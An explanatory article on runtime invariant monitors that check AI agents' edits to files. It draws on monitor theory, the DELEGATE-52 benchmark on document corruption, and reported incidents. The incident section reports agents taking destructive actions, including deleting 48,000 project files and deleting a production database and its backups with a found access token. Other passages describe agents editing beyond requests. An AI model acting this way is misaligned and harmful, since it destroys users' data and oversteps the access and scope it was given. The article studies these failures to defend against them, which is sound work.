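# Runtime Invariant Monitors as a Safeguard Against Destructive Edits by AI Agents

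## What a runtime invariant monitor is

A runtime invariant monitor is a program that checks the edits an AI agent makes to stored files. Before an edit takes effect, the monitor compares the old and new versions of the file and tests whether stated conditions still hold, for example that every heading is still present or that the source files are unchanged. If a condition fails, the monitor can block the edit or warn a person. It runs outside the agent and does not rely on the agent's account of its work. Such monitors matter because agents now edit documents, code, ledgers and databases with little human review, and some of their edits are destructive, meaning they remove or corrupt content the user wanted to keep, whether or not they also make the requested change.

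### AI agents and how they edit

OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and uses tools to act on them, partly on its own, in pursuit of particular goals. In the agents discussed here, a large language model (LLM) chooses each action and writes it as a request, such as "open this file" or "replace this sentence". Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, found the same four abilities in every agent whose model picks its own next step: reading, searching, editing and executing commands.

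Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its staff handbook. The handbook has 10,000 words under 40 headings, and 60 citations to a folder of source documents such as employment contracts, insurance policies and working-time laws. Managers send the agent requests ("add the new parental leave rules", "fix the spelling in chapter 3"), and nobody rereads the whole handbook afterwards.

The agent can make these changes by rewriting the whole file or by writing a patch, which contains only the change. When it rewrites the file, the model outputs all 10,000 words again, even if the request concerned one sentence, and may change any of them. In one common kind of patch, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which documents a tool of this kind, requires the quoted text to match the file exactly and tells developers to return an error if the text appears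 nowhere or in more than one place. Another kind, the unified diff, lists the lines to remove and add, along with some unchanged lines around them so that the software can find the right place.

Patches put less of a file at risk than full rewrites do, and OpenAI's *Apply Patch* advises developers to steer the model toward small, targeted edits. But models sometimes write patches that fail to apply. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often used up its three attempts without applying its change, and that rewriting the full file tended to be more stable overall. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep using full rewrites, even though these expose more text to accidental change.

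Finally, the agent can run a command. A single line can replace "holiday" with "annual leave" in every file in a folder, including the source documents, and the command does not show which files contain the word.

Damage from any of these edits can be hard to see, because language models write fluently. If the agent drops two of eleven exceptions from the sick-pay policy, the remaining nine still read like a complete list. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran 19 models through long chains of editing tasks. They found sparse but severe errors, and even the strongest models they tested had corrupted about a quarter of the content by the end. They note that people who delegate this work may lack the time or expertise to review it. In one of their examples, 200 grams of butter in a recipe becomes 800, but the recipe still has all its parts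 and reads just as well. This loss or distortion of meaning in a file that may still look well formed is called semantic degradation.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts the outcomes of an agent's action into three kinds. In a success, the action has its intended effect. In a clean failure, the action has no effect and the agent receives an error, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and nobody is alerted. For example, an agent may try to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose contents have shifted by one line since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent reports success. A monitor is useful to the extent that it turns silent failures into clean ones.

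### Invariants and contracts

An invariant is a condition that stays true while other things change. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) proposes the related idea of a contract, in which each routine in a program (a named piece of code that other code can call) states its obligations in a form that a computer can check. A precondition states what the caller must ensure before the routine runs, and a postcondition states what the routine must deliver. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer pays 100 francs and hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier is not obliged to deliver it. Similarly, a broken precondition means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the routine.

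Some postconditions need to refer to the past. Meyer's notation has the word "old" for this purpose. A routine that adds a child to a node in a tree must satisfy

child_count = old child_count + 1

An edit invariant works the same way. It is a condition that must hold between the version before an edit and the version after it. Call the stored version *v*, which is the baseline version, and the proposed version *v′*. Three edit invariants for the handbook could then be:

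- Headings(*v*) ⊆ Headings(*v′*), meaning that every heading in the old version is also in the new one. This is a structure check, a check on the form of the file.
- Words(*v′*) / Words(*v*) ≥ 0.9, meaning that at least nine tenths of the length remains. The fraction on the left is the content ratio.
- Sources(*v*) = Sources(*v′*), meaning that the files in the source folder are identical before and after. This is one part of source integrity, which also requires that quotations, citations and figures in the handbook still match their sources.

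An edit contract combines such invariants with conditions specific to the job. It states what must be true before the edit, what must be true after it, and what the edit may change. For a request to update the leave rules, the precondition might be that the agent has read the current version. The postcondition might be that the new rules appear in the text, and the contract might allow changes only in the chapter on leave.

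Researchers have attached contracts to agents' tools. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. The system also allows rules about the order of actions. For example, a rule can allow an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up.

How much a rule protects depends on what enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints on language models by how strongly the surrounding program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction to the model that nothing verifies, such as "never alter the source documents". With a code-checked constraint, a program tests the result and rejects or repairs a violation. With a capability-bound constraint, the model has no means of breaking the rule, as when the agent has permission to read the source folder but not to write to it. An invariant monitor provides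 code-checked constraints. Withholding write permission is a simpler and stronger way to protect the source folder than a monitor. But the agent needs to write to the handbook to do its job, so the handbook's headings and citations need a check.

### The monitor's cycle

The monitor sits between the model's request and the software that writes to the file. Existing tools allow for this. In OpenAI's patch tool, for example, the model only proposes to create, update or delete a file. The developer's application makes the change and reports whether it completed or failed, with a message the model can use to recover.

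The cycle starts when the monitor saves the baseline. For the handbook, the baseline is a copy of the text and a hash of each source document (a short code computed from the file's contents, which in practice changes if the contents do). The monitor has to store the baseline where the agent cannot write, or one bad command could change both the handbook and the record of its original contents. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest backing up files before applying edits, so a careful developer may already have the copy.

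Next the monitor receives the proposed edit and works out what the file would look like. If the edit is a full rewrite, the model's output is already the new version. If it is a patch, the monitor applies it to a scratch copy. If it is a command, the monitor has to run it on a copy of the whole folder, because the command may change any file there.

Then the monitor runs its checks. Suppose a manager has asked for a new travel allowance, and the proposed version has 9,850 words, 39 headings and all 60 citations. The content ratio is 9,850 / 10,000 = 0.985, which passes, and the hashes of the source documents match. But the structure check fails because the heading "Working alone" is missing.

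In the last step, the monitor accepts the edit, refuses it, or warns about it. If it accepts, the new version replaces the old one and becomes the baseline for the next edit. If it refuses, the handbook stays as it was and the agent gets a message naming the missing heading. If it warns, the edit goes ahead and a person gets a notice to review it.

Whether the monitor should refuse an edit or only warn about it depends largely on how much a failed check proves. Failing an exact check proves that the edit broke a stated requirement, such as a rule that all 40 headings must survive. A learned check is based on past correct edits, so failing it shows only that an edit is unusual. If none of the last 200 good edits removed more than 5% of the words, an edit that removes 8% would fail, but it may still be what the manager wanted. Althoubi applies a similar division to shell commands. Exact checks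 block a command, while checks against an incomplete list of valid options only produce a warning. In a test on 9,930 commands, the exact checks caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

### Monitoring, testing, proof and model review

Runtime monitoring is older than AI agents. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report on the field of runtime verification, defines a monitor as a component that runs alongside a system to check it. The report calls a monitor's reaction passive if it barely influences the system and active if it affects what the system does, so a monitor that refuses edits is active.

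Testing also checks behavior, but it uses cases the tester chooses, whereas a monitor checks events as they occur in real use. The company could test its agent on twenty old handbooks before deploying it. Good results would be a reason to trust the agent more, but they would not show that this morning's edit deleted a heading. Programmers also run tests after each change to their code, which is closer to monitoring. Even then, as Althoubi notes, a test will pass if it does not cover the part of the file that the edit corrupted.

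Model checking, a standard method of proving properties before execution, considers every possible run of a system. Because the number of possible states grows explosively, engineers usually have to apply it to parts of a system or to a simplified model, and Ahrendt and colleagues warn that the real system may behave slightly differently from the model. Koohestani (2025) argues in *AgentGuard* that, for AI agents, a proof that holds before deployment may stop holding once the agent interacts with the real world. Runtime verification cannot prove anything about runs it has not observed, but it can give strong guarantees about the run that took place. That is often more useful to someone protecting a handbook, who needs to know whether this version still has its 40 headings.

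Proof also requires someone to state the desired property in a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this step is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Monitors have the same weakness when their rules are complicated, though a person can write a simple rule like "every heading survives" correctly by hand. *Soteria* combines the two approaches, using formal verification of the agent's plan and enforcement while the plan runs.

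Another option is to show both versions to a second language model and ask whether the edit did any harm. A model can read for meaning, so it might catch a change in a notice period from four weeks to four days. But its answer is an opinion and may be wrong. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 score how similar two versions of a document were, and compared its scores with those of programs they had written to break each type of document into its parts, such as ingredients, quantities and steps. Neither GPT 5.4 nor the other general-purpose measures they tried accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. Newer models may well do better, but the user would still have to trust the model's judgment.

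*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between hard and soft evidence. Hard evidence is something a deterministic program can verify without trusting the model, such as by comparing two files or looking up a citation. Soft evidence depends on the model's text being correct. An invariant monitor uses hard evidence and runs quickly; Althoubi's checks typically took under 3 milliseconds per command. However, it can ch​eck only narrow properties. Invariants about what must survive do not establish that the agent did what the manager asked, because an agent that ignored the request and returned the handbook unchanged would satisfy all of them.

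### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm, or false positive, when it objects to an acceptable edit, and it has a miss, or false negative, when it lets a destructive edit through. Suppose the handbook's monitor enforces the three invariants above and also requires that all 60 citations remain. Suppose also that the agent proposes ten edits, each starting from the same baseline. The table groups these edits by whether they were destructive and whether the monitor objected, counting a warning as an objection.

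| | Monitor warns or refuses | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Destructive edit** | **3 caught:** a rewrite drops the parental leave section and its heading; a "tidying" edit cuts the text to 6,000 words; a command changes a term in the source documents as well as the handbook | **1 miss:** a spelling correction also changes the notice period from four weeks to four days |
| **Acceptable edit** | **1 false alarm:** at a manager's request, the agent merges "Travel" and "Expenses" under one new heading | **5 correctly accepted:** two spelling corrections, a new phone number, an extra paragraph on remote work, a clearer introduction |

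The monitor missed one of the four destructive edits, a miss rate of 25%, and flagged one of the six acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of about 17%. The false alarm is easy to resolve, because the manager can confirm that the old headings were supposed to be removed. The miss is more worrying. After that edit, the handbook still has 40 headings, 60 citations and 10,000 words, and the source folder is intact. To catch the error, a check would need to compare the notice period in the handbook with the one in the employment contract it cites.

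## How agents damage what they edit

An agent can damage a file in several ways, some much easier than others to detect by comparing the old and new versions. The simplest is deletion. For example, a manager asks for a shorter chapter on expenses, and the agent leaves out the mileage rates. A content ratio or a structure check might catch this.

Corruption leaves content in place but makes it wrong. If the company's handbook says staff may not carry unused leave into the next year, and the agent drops the "not" while tidying the sentence, the rule then means the opposite. Users can cause this damage themselves. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work after someone falsely tells them it is wrong. If a manager misremembers the pension contribution and complains about the figure in the handbook, the agent might replace the right number with a wrong one.

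An edit can also break the structure that other software relies on. In a word processor, a heading is text with a heading style attached. If the agent swaps the style for large bold type, the page looks the same, but the heading disappears from the automatic table of contents. In a data file, one missing bracket can stop a program from reading any of it. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that edit documents, lists failure to preserve a file's structure among the agents' recurring errors.

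Sometimes an agent makes the requested change and also makes changes nobody requested. For example, a manager wants one phone number corrected, and the agent also rewrites the paragraph around it. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied this in code by planting faults in programs, having models repair them, and comparing each repair with the smallest one that would work. Some repairs passed the tests but changed far more than necessary and introduced extra behavior. An explicit instruction to preserve the rest of the code reduced unnecessary changes in the open-weight models tested (models anyone can download) and made their repairs correct more often. The instruction is easy to add, but it is still a constraint that exists only in the prompt.

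An agent can damage a document even when all its edits are correct. Suppose the agent reads the handbook at 9:00, and a colleague corrects the sick-pay rate at 9:05. At 9:10 the agent saves a full rewrite based on the 9:00 text, which restores the old rate. A monitor that uses the 9:00 version as its baseline will not detect the error, because compared with that version, the agent changed only what the manager wanted changed. *RevGuard* (2026), a system for controlling agents' document edits, helps prevent this by tying the agent's permission to edit to a particular version of the document.

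Lastly, a single command can remove a whole folder or database. If the agent means to empty a temporary folder but gives the wrong path, it may delete the handbook, its source documents and the backups.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

Laban and colleagues built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark to measure how much of a document survives repeated editing by a model. It has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and Python programming. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token averages about three quarters of an English word), 5 to 10 editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks do not need, which imitate the clutter of real work folders.

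Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and experts would have had to write one for every task. The researchers avoided this by making every task reversible. In one environment, the document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. A forward instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and a backward instruction tells it to merge them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any loss or change of meaning counts as damage. The model carries out each instruction in a new session with no memory of the previous one, so it cannot restore the ledger by looking back at the original.

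The reconstruction score compares the document after a number of round trips with the document at the start:

RS@k(*s*) = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

Here *s* is the original document, *k* is the number of interactions (one per instruction), and *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂ is the document after *k*/2 round trips. The similarity function, sim, gives a number from 0 to 1, reported as a percentage.

Each domain has its own similarity function. For recipes, ingredients make up 40% of the score, steps 40% and tips 20%. If the ingredients scored 0.5 and everything else were intact, the recipe would score 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't lower the score, and neither does listing the ingredients in a different order.

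In the main experiment, each model made ten round trips (20 interactions) in each environment. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks repeated.

Under this design, a model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would score 100%. To check whether models were doing this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the instruction. About one step in six was only a partial attempt. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

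### What the models lost

All 19 models lost content over the 20 interactions, with an average loss of about 50%. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% on average. The table gives Laban and colleagues' figures for six of the models. Its last column is the share of runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
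|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, but GPT 5 was nearly 16 points behind by the end, so a short trial would have misled a user choosing between them.

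Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models were "ready", which the researchers defined as still scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met that threshold in Python. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 domains. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models do best in fields where a program can verify the answer, because developers can use those checks in training.

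In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive documents fared better and documents that were mostly prose fared worse. Tasks that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes, although the correlations were weak. A staff handbook is mostly prose, so it is in the riskier group.

The handbook is also long, and GPT 5.4 scored lower on longer documents when the researchers tested it in five domains. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions, but by 3.6 points after 20. At 10,000 words, the handbook would be longer than any document in this test.

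Varied tasks did more damage than repeated ones. GPT 5.4's score ended at about 87% when it made the same round trip ten times, compared with about 67% when the tasks varied. But in a longer experiment that cycled through the same tasks for 100 interactions, its score fell below 60% and was still declining.

All 19 models date from before April 2026, and newer ones probably lose less. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, 16 months later, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The pattern of the losses may last longer and is more useful for designing a monitor.

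### Sudden large losses

Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as drops of at least 10 points in one round trip, account for about 80% of the total loss, so the damage was less gradual than the averages suggest. In other rounds, the models restored the document almost perfectly.

Most of the documents Gemini 3.1 Pro edited had little damage, while a minority lost around half their score. Its average loss hides this difference. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points per run, but only 38.1% of its runs had one, so the affected runs lost about 19.2 / 0.381 ≈ 50 points each to critical failures. All its smaller errors together lowered the score by about 3 points per run.

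The stronger models were not much better at avoiding small errors, but their critical failures came later and in fewer of their interactions. Inspecting only an agent's first few edits is therefore risky. Of GPT 5.4's runs, 13.9% had included a critical failure after two interactions, 42.5% after ten and 55.2% after twenty.

A single edit that ruins a third of a document should be easier for a monitor to catch than a series of small losses. If a document lost 1% with every edit, each edit could pass a rule that allows a loss of up to 10%, and the total could still become serious. But a large fall in the score may not come with a large fall in length, because the strongest models mostly corrupted content rather than deleting it. The benchmark measures only complete round trips, so it cannot show whether the forward or the backward edit did the damage.

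### Tools and the limits of the benchmark

In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the harness, even though it let them make a small change by running a program and leave the rest of the file alone. They lost about 6 points more on average by the end, and GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% instead of 71.5%.

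Part of the explanation is that tools add text for the model to read. The models made roughly 8 to 12 tool calls per task and took in two to five times as many tokens, and language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. The tasks also required understanding the document, so a short program could not complete them. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%; the models still often wrote the files out themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence against patches or a harness designed to make small edits easy.

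Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which people rarely intervene between steps. It measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The note adds that the simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can reduce the losses with verification steps, domain-specific tools and human oversight. This is a fair limit on what the percentages mean, but the note gives no figures for how much such systems help. It also repeats the main findings, a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and an average loss of less than 1% in Python.

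More recent work suggests that complete agent systems still struggle with document editing. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested eight of them on edits in Microsoft Word and checked both the requested change and the rest of the document. Many had trouble with single edits, and even the strongest scored lower when a task combined several. The documents were artificial, designed to isolate particular Word features, so the scores do not predict how often an agent would damage a real handbook.

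### Deleted files and databases

Benchmarks like these provide little evidence about wholesale deletion, and most of what exists comes from people who lost data. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, gives the developer's account of how it happened.

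The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. An existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions instead of deleting them and erased the files they led to, which belonged to the live project. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 (about 13%) were part of the old mirror.

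The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records versions of a project, kept the project's history. The developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere. The agent reported that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

All three articles about this incident go back to one person's testimony. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on the Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar. Antipov notes that there is no independent confirmation of the number of files. Even if the testimony is wrong, a careless cleanup script could do this kind of damage, because junctions lead out of the folder in which they appear. Testing the script on a copy of the mirror might not have been safe, because copied junctions can still lead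 to the live files. The test would need a sandbox, an enclosed environment from which commands cannot reach the live files. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but according to Antipov it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

In the other prominent case, PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, lost its database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the production database (the live one customers depend on) and its backups with a single request to Railway, the service that stored the data.

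*PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, a news item on the site techyes, reports that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live data and the recent backups. It used an access token it had found, which the company had not realized allowed this. According to the item, some of these details come from the chatbot's own explanation. That is weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it.

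Accounts of the consequences differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in a summary marked as AI-generated, mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but techyes reports that the company eventually recovered the data. Both may be right if the loss was temporary. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the incident partly to the company's decision to give an agent access to the production system.

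In both cases the agent could delete the means of recovery along with the data. The developer's Git history was inside the project folder, and PocketOS's recent backups were on the same volume as its database. A monitor's baseline has to be out of the agent's reach for the same reason.

Users have made many similar complaints, with less evidence. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, a blog post by yurukusa, collects three reports from April and May 2026 of Git commands destroying uncommitted work, meaning changes not yet saved to the project's history. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user suspects that a command to delete a small temporary folder lost its final argument as it passed through several programs and so emptied the whole workspace. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum, alleges that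 the company's Antigravity agent aimed a cleanup command at the root of the main hard drive.

These posts suggest that the problem affects more than one company's agent, but they don't show how common it is, and users can be wrong about the cause. One developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping uncommitted changes, then traced the fault to one of their own tools running in the background.

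## What a monitor can decide in principle

Some rules are impossible for any monitor to check, however well it is written. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed, and most of their results apply to agents that edit files.

### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that meet some requirement. For the staff handbook, a state would be the text and its source folder at one moment, and each accepted edit produces the next state.

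A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. "The handbook always has its 40 headings" is an example. If the agent stores a version with 39, the run has broken the rule, and restoring the heading an hour later does not change that. A liveness property requires that some good thing happens eventually, such as "the agent adds the new parental leave rules". However long the agent has put this off, it could still do it, so no unfinished run has broken the rule. For a property *P*, the definitions are:

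- Safety: if a run *σ* is not in *P*, there is a point *i* such that *σᵢβ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *β*, where *σᵢ* is the first *i* states of the run.
- Liveness: for every unfinished run *α*, there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* ∈ *P*.

Edit invariants are safety properties because they prohibit a bad event, which is storing a new version that fails the comparison with the old one. Contracts are also safety properties. Alpern and Schneider classify as safety the requirement that a program never finish with its postcondition false if it started with its precondition true. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Add the parental leave rules without losing a heading" combines a safety property that a monitor can enforce, keeping every heading, with a liveness property that it cannot enforce, eventually adding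 the new text.

### Monitors that halt a run

Schneider argued in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. This is because the monitor knows only the past. Suppose the run so far breaks a rule, but a later step could repair it. The monitor has to stop the run now because the program might end before the repair, so it also blocks runs that would have ended well. The monitor also can't enforce a requirement that the program eventually do something, because there is no definite point at which the program breaks it.

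Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, each with a list of the steps it allows. In his example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that forbids sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton halts the program. Several automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules, so a developer can write the handbook's heading, length and source checks separately.

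The guarantee covers only what the developer has defined as sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. Similarly, a monitor that checks the agent's editing tool but not its command line does not protect against destructive commands.

The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. "The new rules are in the handbook by Friday" is a safety property, since by Saturday it is clear whether the agent broke it, but a monitor cannot stop Friday from passing. If the deadline is the tenth edit instead, the monitor can enforce it by refusing a tenth edit that leaves the new rules out, though the manager still doesn't get the new text.

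### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave monitors more ways to respond. Their truncation automata, like Schneider's automata, can only halt a program. Suppression automata can also drop individual actions, insertion automata can also add actions, and edit automata can do both.

In one example, a customer who takes some apples must pay for them. A monitor that can only halt the run must either let the customer take the apples and risk nonpayment, or halt the run and block honest customers too. An edit automaton can withhold the taking action until it sees what comes next. If the customer pays, it releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

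The same approach suits documents. Suppose the agent moves the section "Working alone" to another chapter in two edits, deleting it and then pasting it into the new chapter. A monitor that checks each edit separately would refuse the deletion. A monitor modeled on an edit automaton would apply both edits to a draft and compare the draft with the baseline once the agent had finished.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property a program can evaluate on runs that eventually end. The automaton withholds actions until the sequence so far is legal, then releases them. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to runs that may never end, where edit automata can still enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties.

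The monitor has this extra power only if it can delay actions. If it must decide whether to forward each action before the program produces the next one, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. An agent usually needs the result of one edit before it chooses the next, but a draft can supply that result while the monitor waits.

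*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a monitor which must decide before an agent's irreversible action, without blocking any acceptable run, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, for example. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. File edits are easier to hold back than emails or bank transfers, provided the agent works on a copy.

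### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. For the rule "every heading survives", soundness means that no stored version lacks an old heading, and transparency means that every edit that keeps the headings goes through intact. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a monitor can be sound by refusing every edit or transparent by accepting every edit.

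Neither soundness nor transparency ensures that a monitor handles bad edits sensibly. Suppose an edit deletes the section "Working alone", and the monitor pastes back only the heading. The result obeys the rule, so the monitor is sound. Transparency does not apply, because the original edit broke the rule. But the section's text is still missing. Taleb et al. (2023) note that a monitor free to change invalid runs in any way could enforce almost any property, though not always usefully, so researchers have proposed limits on those changes.

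Both requirements also depend on the rule as written. A heading check can be sound and transparent and still produce false alarms and misses, because those depend on what the user wanted, which the rule may not express.

### The instruction and the intention

Whether an edit is acceptable often depends on the request as well as the two versions. The general form of an edit invariant is therefore a relation:

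I(before, after, instruction)

The relation is true if the edit satisfies the rule and false otherwise. Some invariants never use the instruction, while others need more information than it contains.

| Invariant | What the monitor needs besides the two versions |
|---|---|
| The source files are identical | Nothing |
| Every old heading survives | Nothing |
| Only the chapter named in the request has changed | The instruction |
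| No heading disappears unless the manager wanted it gone | The manager's intention |
| The new text means what the manager wanted it to mean | The manager's intention |

An instruction can fit several intentions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. If a manager asks the agent to remove duplicate rules on overtime, and two chapters give different rates, the request does not specify which rate to keep. Lahiri argues that only the user can confirm that a formal rule matches what they meant.

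Software can learn part of what a user intends by asking about specific cases. TiCoder, a research tool, has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of correct evaluations of AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small benchmark problems, but the method could also work for a handbook. Before merging two chapters, the agent's software could ask, "Should the heading 'Travel' disappear?" The monitor can then test the edit against the manager's answer.

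### Two cases from the handbook

A monitor can check the rule "no source file changes" using only the files. It lists the names of the files in the source folder before and after the edit, and if the lists differ, the edit has broken the rule. If they match, the monitor compares the old and new versions of each file byte by byte. There are finitely many files of finite length, so the procedure always ends with a yes or a no. Comparing hashes is faster and in practice gives the same answer.

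The rule "no policy is weakened" can reasonably be defined in at least two ways, and a monitor cannot tell which one the company wants by comparing the old and new texts. Suppose the handbook requires staff to report every accident within 24 hours, and the agent changes this to one hour for serious accidents and 48 hours for minor ones. Staff may now wait 30 hours to report a cut finger, so the agent has weakened the policy if weakening means permitting anything the old policy forbade. But they may no longer wait 20 hours to report a serious accident, so the agent has not weakened it if weakening means permitting everything the old policy did and more.

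A program can check for weakening if weakening is defined and the rules are written in a formal language. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers *CheckNoNewAccess* for access policies, which set out who may use which data and services. It compares an updated policy with the existing one and tests whether the update allows any new access. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), mathematical proof backs these checks. A pass means the update allows no new access, but a fail means only that it might. This definition of weakening covers only new access, so an update that took away everyone's access would pass.

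The handbook is written in ordinary prose, so a person or a model would first have to work out what each rule permits. Ray separates conditions that a program can evaluate exactly, such as a daily limit on transfers, from semantic ones, such as whether an email contains personal information. Only a fallible judge can evaluate the semantic ones, but Ray's proofs about enforcement assume that the judge answers correctly.

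Ray also tested 23 models as judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When Ray calibrated one small model, Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10% of the attacks, it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything, but even a perfect judge would have had to, because the calibration method can't certify a 5% limit from only half of the 35 attacks. Still, the difficulty is general, and Dantas and colleagues found no existing method for agents that is sound, complete and scalable while also handling meaning and keeping the agent useful.

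### Why passing the checks does not prove that meaning survived

The argument that invariants cannot certify preserved meaning goes as follows:

1. A monitor applies a finite set of checks, and an edit passes if it satisfies all of them.
2. Many different versions satisfy the same checks. If the handbook contains 200 digits that no check reads, there are 10²⁰⁰ versions that differ only in those digits, and if one of them passes, they all do.
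3. Some of those versions have lost something the user wanted to keep. In one of them, sick pay is 30% of salary instead of 80%.
4. Therefore a destructive edit can pass, and passing does not imply preservation.

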